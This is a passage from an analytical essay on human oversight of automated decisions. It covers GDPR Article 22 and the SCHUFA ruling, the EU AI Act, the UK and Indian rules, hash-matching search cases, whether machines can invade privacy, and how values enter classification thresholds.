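Despite this general preference, he recommended the unblinkered arrangement for most systems in 2012, because the software recognised so few kinds of behaviour that a blinkered operator would have missed too much. Image recognition has improved greatly since then, so his reasoning now supports showing operators less in many settings.

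The same progress weakens his case for having an operator. He argued that surveillance would be less effective without people, which was plausible when software could not recognise somebody tying a shoelace. If a system came to interpret behaviour better than operators do, effectiveness would favour full automation. Anyone who still wanted a person to decide would need another reason, such as that someone should be accountable for the decision.

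### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

European law has had such a rule for years. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* explains that the rule protects people from becoming the mere object of a machine's decision, and connects this protection with human dignity. Weizenbaum had a similar fear about patients whose therapist was a computer.

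The rule has three exceptions. A machine may decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. All three require safeguards. For contract and consent, these must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

The word "solely" seems to leave a loophole, since an organisation could have an employee approve whatever the machine produces. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, dealt with a related problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates scores for how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies them to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the company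 what data it held about her. It told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions.

The Court held that calculating the score could itself be a decision under Article 22, because the word "decision" was broad enough to include it. The calculation was wholly automated, and the score affected OQ significantly because banks almost always refused a loan when it was too low.

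The outcome depended on whether the decision was the score or the bank's refusal of the loan. SCHUFA produced the score without human involvement, whereas a bank employee might have had some part in the refusal. The Court also gave a practical reason for treating the score as the decision. If the score were only a preparatory step, SCHUFA would not have to explain it to OQ, and the bank could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

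This is an important refinement of the division of labour because it considers how much the machine influences the decision, not only whether a person has the final say. However, the Court of Justice of the European Union did not say how heavily a lender must rely on a score before the score counts as the decision. Following it in "almost all cases" was enough, but following it in 70% might not be. The test is also awkward for good systems, because a more accurate score gives lenders more reason to follow it, which makes it more likely to count as an automated decision.

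By the same reasoning, if officers recalled nearly every tagged person whose status turned red, the red status would be the decision. (The GDPR would not normally govern that case, because separate rules apply when public authorities process data to enforce criminal penalties.)

### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in policing, recruitment and the courts, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other bodily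 features, two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

Under Article 14, it is not enough to put a person next to a machine, since that person also needs information, training and a way to reject its output. But this ensures only that an officer can disagree with the machine, and the officer could go years without doing so.

The article does not yet bind anyone, because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. Those duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed fields such as policing and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

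### Britain's looser rules

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles, which appear in the British version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), took effect on 5 February 2026. Lewis Silkin's *UK data reform becomes reality* (2026) describes the result as "a permission but with safeguards regime". A machine may now take most significant decisions alone, but restrictions close to the old ones remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnicity or religion.

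Suppose a warehouse uses software to dismiss workers who scan parcels too slowly. Under the EU's rule, the company would have to show that one of the three exceptions applied. Under the British rule, data protection law allows the dismissals as long as the company tells workers about the decisions and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. (Employment law might still object.)

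Under Britain's change, a worker may lose their job before any manager has looked at the case, and a manager may look at it only if the worker asks. In Macnish's terms, that is full automation with a right to complain. The EU allows this arrangement only as an exception to its general rule, while Britain's change makes it the normal position. It could work well for people who know their rights and have time to use them, but a worker who needs another job quickly may not ask for a review.

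Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", which is a better test than whether someone clicked a button. Anyone applying it must consider how far the decision depended on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. But Article 22D lets a minister declare, with Parliament's approval, that human involvement in a given type of case is or is not meaningful. The SCHUFA judges looked at what banks did with the scores, whereas a British minister could settle the same matter by definition, regardless of what happens in practice.

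### India's draft rules for courts

India's Supreme Court has proposed much stricter limits for judges. In June 2026 it published a draft, *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (Supreme Court of India, 2026), which would cover every court and tribunal in the country. The court later extended the consultation to 15 July, and in November the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) still called the rules a draft.

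The draft contains a presumption in favour of responsible adoption of AI and lists many permitted uses, including transcription, translation, legal research and scheduling. But AI must remain "strictly subservient to human judgment", and no court may reach an outcome through an algorithm alone. A judge who relies on AI is solely accountable for the decision and cannot escape blame by saying that the system was opaque or had invented something.

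The draft also bans some uses outright. Courts may not use AI for any kind of risk scoring, including estimates of whether a defendant will flee or reoffend, or for assessing whether a witness is credible. No authority may relax these bans. The bans would rule out the commercial risk score that Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed in *Loomis*. They would also rule out the model from the New York bail study, even if a judge treated its estimate as one consideration among many.

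The draft does allow a judge to use AI output when deciding a sentence, provided the judge treats it as advice and evaluates the question independently. A court could consult a machine about how long a defendant should spend in prison, but not about how likely he is to turn up for trial. This is the opposite of what one would expect if the aim were simply to let machines supply information while people judge. The evidence for machines is also strongest on predictions such as court attendance.

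One possible justification is that advice on a sentence can come with reasons that a judge can examine, whereas a risk score is a single number. A judge may find it hard to do anything with that number except follow or ignore it, and the banks in the SCHUFA case nearly always followed the score they were given. The worry is reasonable, but a ban also gives up the gains that better predictions might bring. The draft is also too lenient in one respect. Officials must normally take reasonable care to verify AI output before using it, but they can skip this step by recording their reasons in writing.

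### How judges defend the division

Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, defended a similar arrangement in a June 2026 *Daily Telegraph* article, which Scottish Legal News summarises in *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*. He thinks AI can be invaluable for navigating large amounts of material, as in a complex fraud case. But he says it lacks a judge's ability to empathise with people and "their failings and their follies", and that a judge's impressions and emotional responses matter as well as logic. He therefore wants judges to check AI-generated material for nuance and moral sensitivity as well as for accuracy.

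His point about impressions is stronger for predictions than for moral decisions. Grove's meta-analysis gives a judge reason to distrust her feeling that a defendant will abscond. But deciding whether to show mercy to a frightened nineteen-year-old is not a prediction, and the meta-analysis does not show that empathy makes a judge worse at it.

Sumption also argues that people will accept an adverse decision from a human being more readily than one that seems to come from a machine. This is a claim about perceived legitimacy, so researchers can test it. If it were false, or stopped being true as people got used to machines, this part of his case would fail.

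John Kralik, who spent sixteen years as a judge in Los Angeles County, is more specific about what people must do. In March 2026, Kralik was alarmed to read in a newspaper that some judges were using an AI program called Learned Hand to help with rulings. Kralik had thought it would be longer before computers replaced judges and their clerks. By September, in *The thinking judge cannot be automated*, Kralik (2026) accepted AI as a tool but insisted that judges personally read the key pleadings and evidence, assess the law and the credibility of witnesses, and reason through and write the essential parts of their decisions.

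Kralik's version of the division is demanding. A judge who reads an AI's draft carefully, agrees with it and signs it would satisfy many rules about human oversight, but not his. His version also saves much less time, since reading and writing take up a large part of a judge's day. This would probably not trouble Sumption, who already expects the gains from AI to disappoint ministers.

Other judges have only predicted that the division will last. Lat's *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can’t Replace Them (Yet)* quotes the US Chief Justice, John Roberts, who wrote in 2023 that "human judges will be around for a while". That may well be right, but it does not establish whether human judges should remain.

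### What the division takes for granted

Macnish, the lawmakers and the judges all assume that a machine can detect and classify without also evaluating. The margin of error in the ankle-tag example gives some reason to doubt this, because whoever set it helped decide whether an officer would hear about the man's walk. A blinkered camera operator likewise sees and judges only the people who meet somebody else's definition of "suspicious".

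This view also assumes that the person at the end of the process actually judges. Macnish worried that an operator who trusted the computer might approve all its suggestions without checking them. He proposed deliberately letting some false alarms through, because an operator who knows that 60% of alerts are mistaken is less likely to approve them automatically.

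## Whether a machine can be an observer

Macnish wanted camera operators to see only the screens that a computer had flagged, mainly to protect the privacy of people on the other screens. But the computer still processes those screens, so this protects people only if being processed by a computer is less intrusive than being watched by a person. Governments and companies rely on the same assumption when they scan emails, phone records and stored files in quantities that no staff could read.

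### The case that nobody is watching

In December 2005, President George W. Bush admitted that he had ordered the National Security Agency to listen in on some Americans without court orders. In the debate that followed, the federal appeals judge Richard Posner wrote that "machine collection and processing of data cannot, as such, invade privacy". Müller (2009), in *Would You Mind Being Watched by Machines?*, quotes this as an explicit version of an increasingly popular defence of surveillance.

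Posner argued in a 2008 article that search programs "are not sentient beings", so only a search by a person should raise legal issues. Kerr (2019) disagrees in *Schrödinger's Robot*, but reports that most jurists and scholars who have considered the question side with Posner. One of them, Matthew Tokson, holds that people suffer no legally recognised loss of privacy when their information reaches only automated systems.

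This view fits some ordinary cases. Hardly anyone minds when a phone company's computer adds up how long a customer spoke to her doctor and prints a bill. In the early days of Gmail, Google's programs chose advertisements based on the content of each email. A Google executive told the security expert Bruce Schneier that worrying about this was "like worrying about your dog seeing you naked".

Schneier, in *The Problem With Computer Surveillance*, an extract from a 2015 book, replies that the reasons we don't mind a dog watching us do not apply to a computer. A dog does not understand what it sees or base later decisions on it as a person would, and it cannot tell anyone. A computer processes what it receives and acts on the result. It may also keep the data or alert a person, and the people concerned cannot check whether it has. Hackers could steal the data, the company could change its policy,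 or the FBI could demand a copy.

Posner could accept most of these dangers, because they end with a person looking at the data. He would say that until then privacy is at risk but intact. Schneier also points out that we would object to a camera in the bedroom even if rules governed when the police could watch the footage, though perhaps only because we expect somebody to break the rules. Schneier's point that the computer acts on what it processes is harder for Posner to answer, since a computer can do that even if nobody ever looks.

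Posner's position also has an awkward consequence for oversight. In 2012 the NSA told two senators that finding out how many Americans it had eavesdropped on would itself violate Americans' privacy. In *Computers vs. Humans*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, Stanley (2012) suggests that the agency may have held many messages that computers had scanned but nobody had read, so its staff would have had to read them to produce a count. If only people can invade privacy, the agency's objection was reasonable, and the senators' attempt to check on the programme would have caused the first intrusion.

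### Müller's dilemma

Müller argues that data mining, the use of programs to find patterns in large collections of data, breaches privacy whether or not the programs understand what they process:

1. Data-mining programs systematically analyse people's data.
2. A program either understands what it analyses or does not.
3. If it does, it breaches those people's privacy.
4. If it does not, a human being must complete the analysis, which also breaches their privacy.
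5. So data mining breaches their privacy.

He allows exceptions where people have consented or the law authorises the breach. A bank's customers, for example, may have agreed to any analysis that prevents fraud on their cards, including searches for patterns nobody had thought of when they signed up.

Step 3 was about possible future machines, since Müller thought almost everyone agreed that the computers of his day understood nothing. On his account, privacy concerns what *other persons* can find out, but he does not explain why a machine that understood an email would count as a person. Understanding an email is also less demanding than understanding moral reasons, so a machine might manage the first without the second.

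Müller gives more support to step 4. Programs that look for something as rare as terrorism flag many innocent people, and an investigator has to sort them out. In 2006 the *Washington Post* reported that a US government database of terrorism suspects held 325,000 names, which officials said belonged to more than 200,000 people. Müller thinks almost all of them must have been innocent. He also argues that the investigator has to look at private records to check a flag, but a flag that weak does not give her legal grounds to look. He concludes that blanket analysis should face the same legal controls as searches by people, which would rule out using it on whole populations.

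Step 4 fails for a system that acts with no person involved. Suppose an email provider's program classifies a woman's messages as fraud and closes her account, and no employee ever reads them. She loses ten years of correspondence, but if the program does not understand the messages, nobody does, so on Müller's definition nobody has breached her privacy. An employee who read one message, realised it was a joke and left the account open would have breached it. On this definition, a company could stop breaching its customers' privacy by removing all employees from the process.

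Müller considered such systems, but wrote that data mining for security purposes without people was "currently impossible". One of the experts he cites, K. A. Taipale, said that data mining *should* not trigger police action automatically, which is advice, not a technical limit. Step 4 may have fairly described counter-terrorism when Müller wrote, but it does not hold for automated decisions in general, because Robodebt later sent people debt notices without human review.

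A lack of understanding can also make things worse for the person concerned. Stanley imagines a crude program that takes the words "globalization really sucks" literally and classifies the speaker as an activist, missing his sarcastic tone and his seat on the board of an international bank. A subtler program would recognise the sarcasm. Stanley concludes that we should measure invasions of privacy by their real-world consequences and not by the observer's intelligence. Müller's dilemma leaves out these consequences, but they are not enough to define an invasion of privacy. A lodger who secretly reads his landlady's diary and never mentions it has invaded her privacy without any consequences for her.

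### What the machine can do with the information

In *Privacy and Artificial Agents, or, Is Google Reading My Email?*, Chopra and White ask what a program with access to somebody's data is "both able and empowered to do" with it. They consider it irrelevant that only a program has had access. Suppose a company runs the same software over the same emails for two purposes, to filter spam and to report customers' illnesses to their insurers. The spam filter can only move a message to another folder, so it threatens very little, but the reporting program can lead insurers to raise a customer's premiums.

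Chopra and White also draw on the law of agency, which deals with people who act on behalf of others. When an employee learns something at work, the law may treat the employer as knowing it too. They expect this to apply increasingly to programs as programs get better at extracting meaning from text, so a company might no longer be able to claim ignorance of its customers' emails. This answers Posner without claiming that programs are sentient, because the company is the observer and the program is its means of observing.

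A practical advantage of this approach is that a regulator can check what a program has permission to do more easily than what it understands. But permissions can change overnight, and a highly capable program that is harmless because it has few of them can become harmful when its owner grants it more.

Kerr goes further and treats the machine itself as an observer. He starts from a definition by the philosopher David Matheson, on which privacy is a matter of other people's ignorance:

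*S* has privacy about *P* with respect to *I* if and only if *I* does not know *P*.

Here *S* is a person, *P* is a fact about her and *I* is whoever might find it out. Kerr adds that privacy comes in degrees. *S* has less of it if *I* knows more facts about her, or if more people know the same fact. Following the philosopher Martijn Blaauw, he also holds that states weaker than knowledge, such as a true belief with some justification, can reduce privacy. So the question is whether a machine can have beliefs of the right kind about *S*.

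Kerr thinks a machine can be an observer, and relies on a theory associated with Alvin Goldman, that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. A sharp-eyed shop assistant might infer that a shopper is pregnant from the cocoa-butter lotion, large bag, zinc and magnesium supplements and bright blue rug in her trolley. The American retailer Target used an algorithm to identify customers who were probably pregnant so it could advertise to them. If the assistant's inference diminishes the shopper's privacy, Kerr sees no reason to deny that the algorithm's does too.

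An observer needs more than reliability, since a thermometer reliably registers the temperature without knowing that the room is warm. The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars therefore required anyone with knowledge to recognise that their own reports are reliable. Kerr prefers Robert Brandom's weaker condition, that the observer must grasp what would support the belief, and says that many robots already meet it. His example is Xavier, a Carnegie Mellon University robot that estimates its position in a building and revises the estimate as new sensor readings arrive.

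Xavier is weak evidence for this. Engineers call its estimate a "belief", but they mean a set of probabilities over possible positions. Johnson and colleagues similarly used "judgement" for a colour code. Xavier's estimate also concerns its own location, not any person.

Kerr's other condition is that the machine can act on its beliefs in ways that affect people's lives. This is an odd requirement for an observer, since the lodger with the diary did nothing. It also excludes little, because a porch light with a motion sensor reliably registers a visitor and acts on it by switching on. Kerr needs Brandom's condition to distinguish the retailer's algorithm from the porch light, but his evidence is weakest for that condition.

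He claims only that machines can diminish privacy, and does not settle when this wrongs anybody. The shopping example may be enough to support that claim. The retailer's record marks the woman as pregnant, is probably right, and changes how the retailer treats her. Chopra and White can accept all of this without deciding whether an algorithm has beliefs, which is a good reason to prefer their account.

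Neither account depends on whether people feel watched. Calo (2010), in *Peeping HALs*, points out that people react to a machine with a face or a voice as if somebody were there, even when it collects no information. He fears that such machines will leave us with too little solitude. Kerr accepts that a toy such as the Elf on the Shelf can make people feel watched. But he argues that, because the toy cannot form beliefs, it does not diminish their privacy unless it passes information to something more sophisticated.

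### Files that a computer matched and nobody opened

American appeals courts have had to decide a practical version of this question. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches by the government but does not restrict private parties. The police usually need a warrant before they look through someone's private papers. Under the *private search doctrine*, however, if a private party has already searched something and hands it over, the police may repeat that search without a warrant but may not go beyond it.

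Two Supreme Court cases set the limits. In *Walter v. United States* (1980), a company received boxes of film by mistake. Its employees read the explicit labels, tried unsuccessfully to view a film by holding it up to the light, and called the FBI, whose agents watched the films with a projector. The Court found a violation. The reason given in the leading opinion was that the agents had gone further than the employees.

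In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), employees of a delivery company opened a damaged parcel and found bags of white powder inside. The Court held that a federal agent needed no warrant to look again, because there was a "virtual certainty" that he would find nothing else of significance. The agent also tested the powder, which the employees had not done. The Court allowed the test because it could reveal only whether the powder was cocaine.

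The recent cases involve *hash matching*. A hash is a short string of characters that an algorithm calculates from a file. Identical files have the same hash, and different files are extremely unlikely to share one. Nobody can reconstruct a picture from its hash.

At Google, a trained employee looks at an image, decides that it appears to show child sexual abuse and adds its hash to a list. Google's computers then compare the hashes of uploaded files with those on the list. If one matches, Google sends the file to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a clearinghouse that Congress established, and the Center forwards it to the police. Sometimes a Google employee opens the file first, but often nobody does. The Center received 18.4 million reports from technology companies in 2018.

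In June 2015, Google reported four of Luke Wilson's email attachments. Each had a code for the type of abuse and the child's approximate stage of development, but nobody at Google or the Center had opened them. A San Diego officer opened them without a warrant, then used detailed descriptions of the pictures to obtain warrants for Wilson's email account and home. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Judge Berzon held for the Ninth Circuit that the officer had violated the Fourth Amendment, and the court vacated Wilson's conviction. A California appeals court had approved the search of the same four files a year earlier.

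Ryan Maher emailed himself a single matching file, which a New York State Police investigator opened without a warrant. Later searches found about 4,000 images and five videos. In *United States v. Maher* (2024), Judge Raggi agreed with Berzon that opening the file required a warrant, but Maher's conviction stood because the police had believed in good faith that they did not need one.

Nico Lowers uploaded 156 files to Google Drive in September 2019, and every one matched. Google's staff opened 31 of them. A detective in Virginia later opened at least three of the other 125 without a warrant. In *United States v. Lowers*, Judge Thacker (2026) held for the Fourth Circuit that this was an unreasonable search. The detective could lawfully have looked at any of the 31 files that Google's staff had opened.

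Lowers's conviction also stood, because the link between the illegal search and the evidence against him was too remote. According to Daigle Law Group's *Hash Hits, Human Eyes, and the Limits of Private Search* (2026), seven months separated the two. During that time he agreed to interviews, let the police search his phone and laptop, and confessed.

In July 2026 the Eleventh Circuit reached the opposite conclusion about such searches. Google had found four illegal files in Richard Brillhart's accounts. Its staff had viewed three, and only a hash match identified the fourth. A police officer looked at all four without a warrant. In *United States v. Brillhart*, Judge Newsom (2026) held that this was lawful because the hash match was itself a valid private search. The Fifth Circuit had reached the same result in 2018 and the Sixth in 2020, so the ruling left the courts that had decided the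 question split three to three.

### What the officers learned

The courts that require no warrant think that the police learn nothing important by opening a matched file. The Fifth Circuit compared opening the file to the chemical test in *Jacobsen*, which only confirmed what the agent suspected. The Sixth Circuit rejected that comparison but thought hash matching so reliable that the officer was virtually certain to see a picture that a Google employee had already seen. It cited an estimate that two different files have a one in 9.2 quintillion chance of sharing a hash. In a passage reprinted in the case note *CA11*, Newsom reasoned that the computer merely made it unnecessary for a second person to check what the first had already concluded.

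Berzon and Raggi reply that the officers learned a good deal by looking at the file. They already knew that it matched something an unnamed employee had once classified, but now they also knew how many children it showed, roughly how old the children were and what was happening to them. Google apparently does not keep the original pictures, so its staff could not have supplied these details. Berzon and Raggi compare the match to the labels in *Walter*, which were good evidence of what was on the films but no substitute for watching them. If a match was wrong, the officer would be looking at somebody's innocent and possibly embarrassing photograph.

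They also stress that Fourth Amendment rights are personal. The Google employee had looked at somebody else's copy, in which Wilson had no privacy interest. Berzon imagines that whoever received the films in *Walter* had already seen another copy of one of them and told the police it was obscene. She argues that the police would still have needed a warrant to play the copy in the box. On this view, the reliability of hash matching is a reason for a judge to grant a warrant, but the police still have to ask for one.

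Berzon and Raggi have the stronger argument about information. Newsom answers that the officer must learn something else *of significance*, and for him the significant fact is that the file shows child sexual abuse. That is defensible when a match is exact, although a Google manager told the court in Maher's case that the company's method finds "exact or very similar images". But the officer in *Wilson* relied on the details to get his first warrant, and the trial court found that his application would have failed without them, so they must have been significant to that extent.

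None of these judges relies on the computer being an observer in Kerr's sense. Newsom remarks that a computer never "sees" an image as we do. In his account, a Google employee was the observer when she looked at the first copy, and the computer applied her conclusion to the second. For Berzon and Raggi, the computer compared two strings of characters, and the police officer was the first person to see the suspect's picture.

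Posner's principle therefore helps the suspect here. If only people can observe, nobody had observed Wilson's attachments before the officer opened them, so the officer needed a warrant. The more a court treats the computer as having already seen the file, the less privacy the suspect has. People who argue that machines can invade privacy usually want to restrain surveillance, but in these cases their argument could let the police look at more without a warrant.

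Raggi's reasoning offers a way to avoid this. She accepts that Google's computer searched Maher's file in a limited sense, but holds that it searched only the hash. A machine can then count as an observer of what it found, and the rest of the file remains private.

The Supreme Court has reasoned similarly about dogs. In *United States v. Place* (1983), it held that letting a trained dog sniff luggage for drugs is not a search, because the sniff discloses only whether drugs are present. The same reasoning would apply if a machine did the sniffing. Raggi adds that when a dog reacts to a closed container, the police generally still need a warrant to open it. A hash match reveals similarly little, but a program that described every photograph in an account would reveal far more, even if nobody read the descriptions.

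Newsom's reasoning also depends on a person having seen the same picture first, so it would not obviously extend to software that recognises abuse in new pictures. Raggi mentions an earlier case in which an algorithm flagged suspicious images by their shapes and colours. With a system like that, there may be no earlier human conclusion for the computer to apply.

### Whether an observer is a judge

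A machine could be an observer by Kerr's test, or by Chopra and White's, without judging anything. The retailer's algorithm detects a pattern of purchases, classifies a customer as pregnant and sends her advertisements. Its output affects how the retailer treats her, but the algorithm does not assess whether her pregnancy is a good thing.

Hash matching only finds that two strings are the same, though it can look more like judging because the computer reports the file as apparent child sexual abuse, a damning label. People made the evaluative judgements. Legislators decided that possessing such images is a crime, a Google employee decided that a particular picture was one of them, and a court decided whether the man who had it was guilty.

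Judging does not require observing either. An appeal judge can reach a verdict about the events of an evening from the papers alone, and a machine could in principle do the same with a file that people had compiled. Showing that a computer has not observed the tagged man therefore does not show that it cannot judge him.

The tagging system comes close to meeting Kerr's conditions for an observer when it records a zone breach, a category that carries no blame. If the category were "suspicious movement", it would be much harder to say that the system had only observed the man.

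## Where classification and interpretation become evaluation

If machines are to detect and people are to judge, the machines need labels such as "zone breach" that they can apply without evaluating anybody. But someone still has to decide which labels to use, how much evidence each one requires and what a labelled event shows about the person. Each of these decisions can involve value judgements before any official sees the case.

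### How much evidence is enough

The best-known argument about how much evidence is enough comes from the philosopher Richard Rudner. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), he argued that scientists make value judgements when they reason, and not only when they choose what to study. No evidence completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of some poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of such mistakes *inductive risk*.

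Monitoring systems face the same problem whenever they flag someone. Suppose a system estimates a probability *p* that the man with the ankle tag really left his zone. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm (a "false positive") and C_FN the cost of a miss (a "false negative"). Flagging him does harm only if he stayed inside, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. Ignoring him does harm only if he left, so its expected cost is *p* × C_FN. Flagging is the cheaper option when

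(1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN.

Adding *p* × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < *p* × (C_FP + C_FN), so the system should flag him if

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives the same rule. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, as in an example from *Classifier Calibration* (2021), the threshold is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. When *p* is 0.3, only a system with the second threshold flags the man, even though both systems assign the same probability to where he was.

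A designer who flags whatever is more likely than not has still chosen how to weigh the two kinds of mistake, even without thinking about it. A threshold of 0.5 is correct only if flagging a case wrongly is exactly as bad as missing one that should be flagged.

The rule also assumes that only wrong decisions do harm. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) points out that a decision-maker has to value all four possible outcomes, including correct flags and correct decisions to leave someone alone. It calls thresholds "value-laden" for this reason. The harm may differ from person to person. A false alarm does more harm to a man who would lose his job over it. One could give him a higher threshold, but then two men with the same probability would be treated differently.

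The rule works only if the system's probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that about 80% of the cases it scores at 0.8 turn out to be real. If only 60% of them are, a service that chose the 0.8 threshold will flag people it should have left alone by its own weighing of false alarms against missed cases. Calibration is a factual property that engineers can measure without taking a position on how bad a false alarm is.

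### What a flag means when offenders are rare

Suppose the police screen 1,000,000 people, of whom 100 are offenders, with a detector that flags 99% of offenders and 1% of everyone else. It flags 99 offenders and 9,999 innocent people, so one in 102 of the people flagged is an offender.

Under the threshold rule, acting on one of these flags makes sense only if a miss is more than 101 times as bad as a false alarm. That could easily be true if acting means glancing at a file, but it is much harder to believe if acting means arresting someone. Someone who thinks leaving an offender free is ten times as bad as arresting an innocent person should not arrest anybody based on this detector alone.

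If the police used the same detector on 1,000 people of whom 100 were offenders, it would flag 99 offenders and 9 innocent people, so 92% of the flags would be right. The detector's error rates would be the same, but the chance that a flag was right would be very different. Whoever decides which people to screen therefore partly decides how often a flag is wrong.

Overall accuracy hides this. The detector classifies 99% of the million people correctly, but a program that never flagged anybody would classify 99.99% of them correctly. Karaca (2021) makes the same point in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling* about a program that tells every patient they do not have cancer. Accuracy counts a missed cancer and an unnecessary further test as equally bad, which hardly any doctor would accept.

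### Whether a system could report only probabilities

In 1956 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists do not need to accept or reject hypotheses, because their job is to supply probabilities that other people can use to decide what to do. Karaca recounts Jeffrey's example of a polio vaccine that might contain active virus. A doctor deciding whether to give it to a child and a vet deciding whether to give it to a monkey face different stakes. A scientist who declared the vaccine safe or unsafe for both would impose one threshold on two different decisions.

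A tagging system could follow Jeffrey's advice by reporting a 0.3 probability of breach instead of just "breach". An officer might reasonably telephone the man at that probability, since a needless call does little harm, but would need far more evidence before recalling him to prison. The word "breach" alone doesn't show whether the evidence is strong enough for either action. Under Jeffrey's approach, somebody who knows what will happen next, rather than the system, makes the value judgement about how much evidence is enough.

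Rudner had anticipated the objection. He answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.3 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.3, so the same problem arises. This answer is not very convincing, because a weather forecaster can be 30% confident of rain without first accepting a separate hypothesis about her own confidence.

The philosopher Daniel Steel, whom Karaca quotes, has a better answer. To calculate a probability, somebody must accept certain data, background knowledge and a statistical model, any of which could be mistaken. If engineers discard every position recorded with a weak satellite signal, for example, they will raise fewer false alarms about people who live among tall buildings, but they may miss a man who leaves his zone through a tunnel. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, also accepts that critics were right about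 the original argument, but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise governments.

With machine learning, judgements about how bad each error is can enter even earlier. In *cost-sensitive* training, engineers assign a penalty to each type of mistake before training starts, and the training procedure looks for the model with the lowest total penalty. Karaca points out that different penalties produce different models from the same data. Such a model may therefore be unable to give a neutral probability. A bank that fears bad loans more than lost customers, for example, would build that preference into its model.

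According to Karaca, once the engineers have chosen the test data and a suitable measure, how well the model's predictions fit those data is a factual question, but whether the fit is good enough for the model's intended use depends on values. To this extent Karaca agrees with Jeffrey.

The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson argues in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* that values also enter through choices in the algorithm's design. Sterkenburg's *Values in Machine Learning* describes one of her examples, a sleeping drug that regulators approved after trials that treated everyone's metabolism as male. This gave the trials simplicity, which looks like a purely scientific virtue, but it led women to take doses that were too high.

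Sterkenburg thinks some of the general arguments for this conclusion are too hasty. In 1989, researchers built a network to read handwritten digits. They assumed that a feature worth detecting in one part of an image is probably worth detecting elsewhere, which is a reason to expect accuracy and has nothing to do with politics. But they also made choices for mathematical convenience that the evidence did not require. Sterkenburg concludes that such choices are unavoidable in practice, and leaves open whether convenience belongs with social and ethical values. It seems a mistake to group them, because deciding whether a wrongful arrest is worse than a missed offender requires a view about right and wrong, and preferring an easier calculation does not.

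Judgements about whether prediction works also carry inductive risk. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a research challenge whose scores suggested that people's life outcomes are only weakly predictable. If that conclusion is wrong, governments may settle for less effective policies. If researchers wrongly concluded the opposite, governments could waste money on algorithms that harm the people they were meant to help.

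### Words that describe and evaluate

Anyone can check "zone breach" against a map, whatever they think of the man. But calling an act "cruel" condemns it as well as describing it. The description is usually that the act caused suffering and that the person responsible enjoyed this or was indifferent to it. In 1985 the philosopher Bernard Williams called concepts of this kind *thick*. "Abusive", "brave" and "treacherous" are other examples. "Wrong" is thin by comparison, because it condemns an act but barely describes it.

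Philosophers disagree about whether the description in a word like "cruel" can be separated from the evaluation. R. M. Hare thought it could. On his view, "cruel" combines a description, such as "causes suffering for its own sake", with an attitude against whatever fits it. If he is right, a machine could look for acts that match the description and leave the attitude to a person.

John McDowell doubted that anyone could write moral judgement down as rules. A surgeon can cause pain without being cruel, while a father who says nothing when his daughter shows him her drawing may be very cruel. McDowell argued that we should not expect the cruel cases to have anything in common that somebody could recognise without understanding what is bad about cruelty. If he is right, nobody could give a machine a neutral description by which to identify cruelty.

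Pekka Väyrynen holds instead that speakers usually convey the evaluation by using a thick word, and that it is not part of the word's meaning. If he is right, a system might use "cruel" purely as a description. But people reading its reports would still take them as condemnation, so the practical problem would remain.

McDowell's argument does not rule out automation, since a classifier can learn from labelled examples instead of a description. If the classifier sorted new acts much as people do, that would show that some procedure can track the use of "cruel", but not that the procedure was neutral, because the people who labelled the examples were evaluating them.

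The label "toxic", common in online moderation, raises the same difficulty. In 2017 Jigsaw, a unit of Google, released Perspective, a tool that scored comments for toxicity. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Researchers can check, at least in principle, whether people leave, but whether a comment is unreasonable is an evaluative question.

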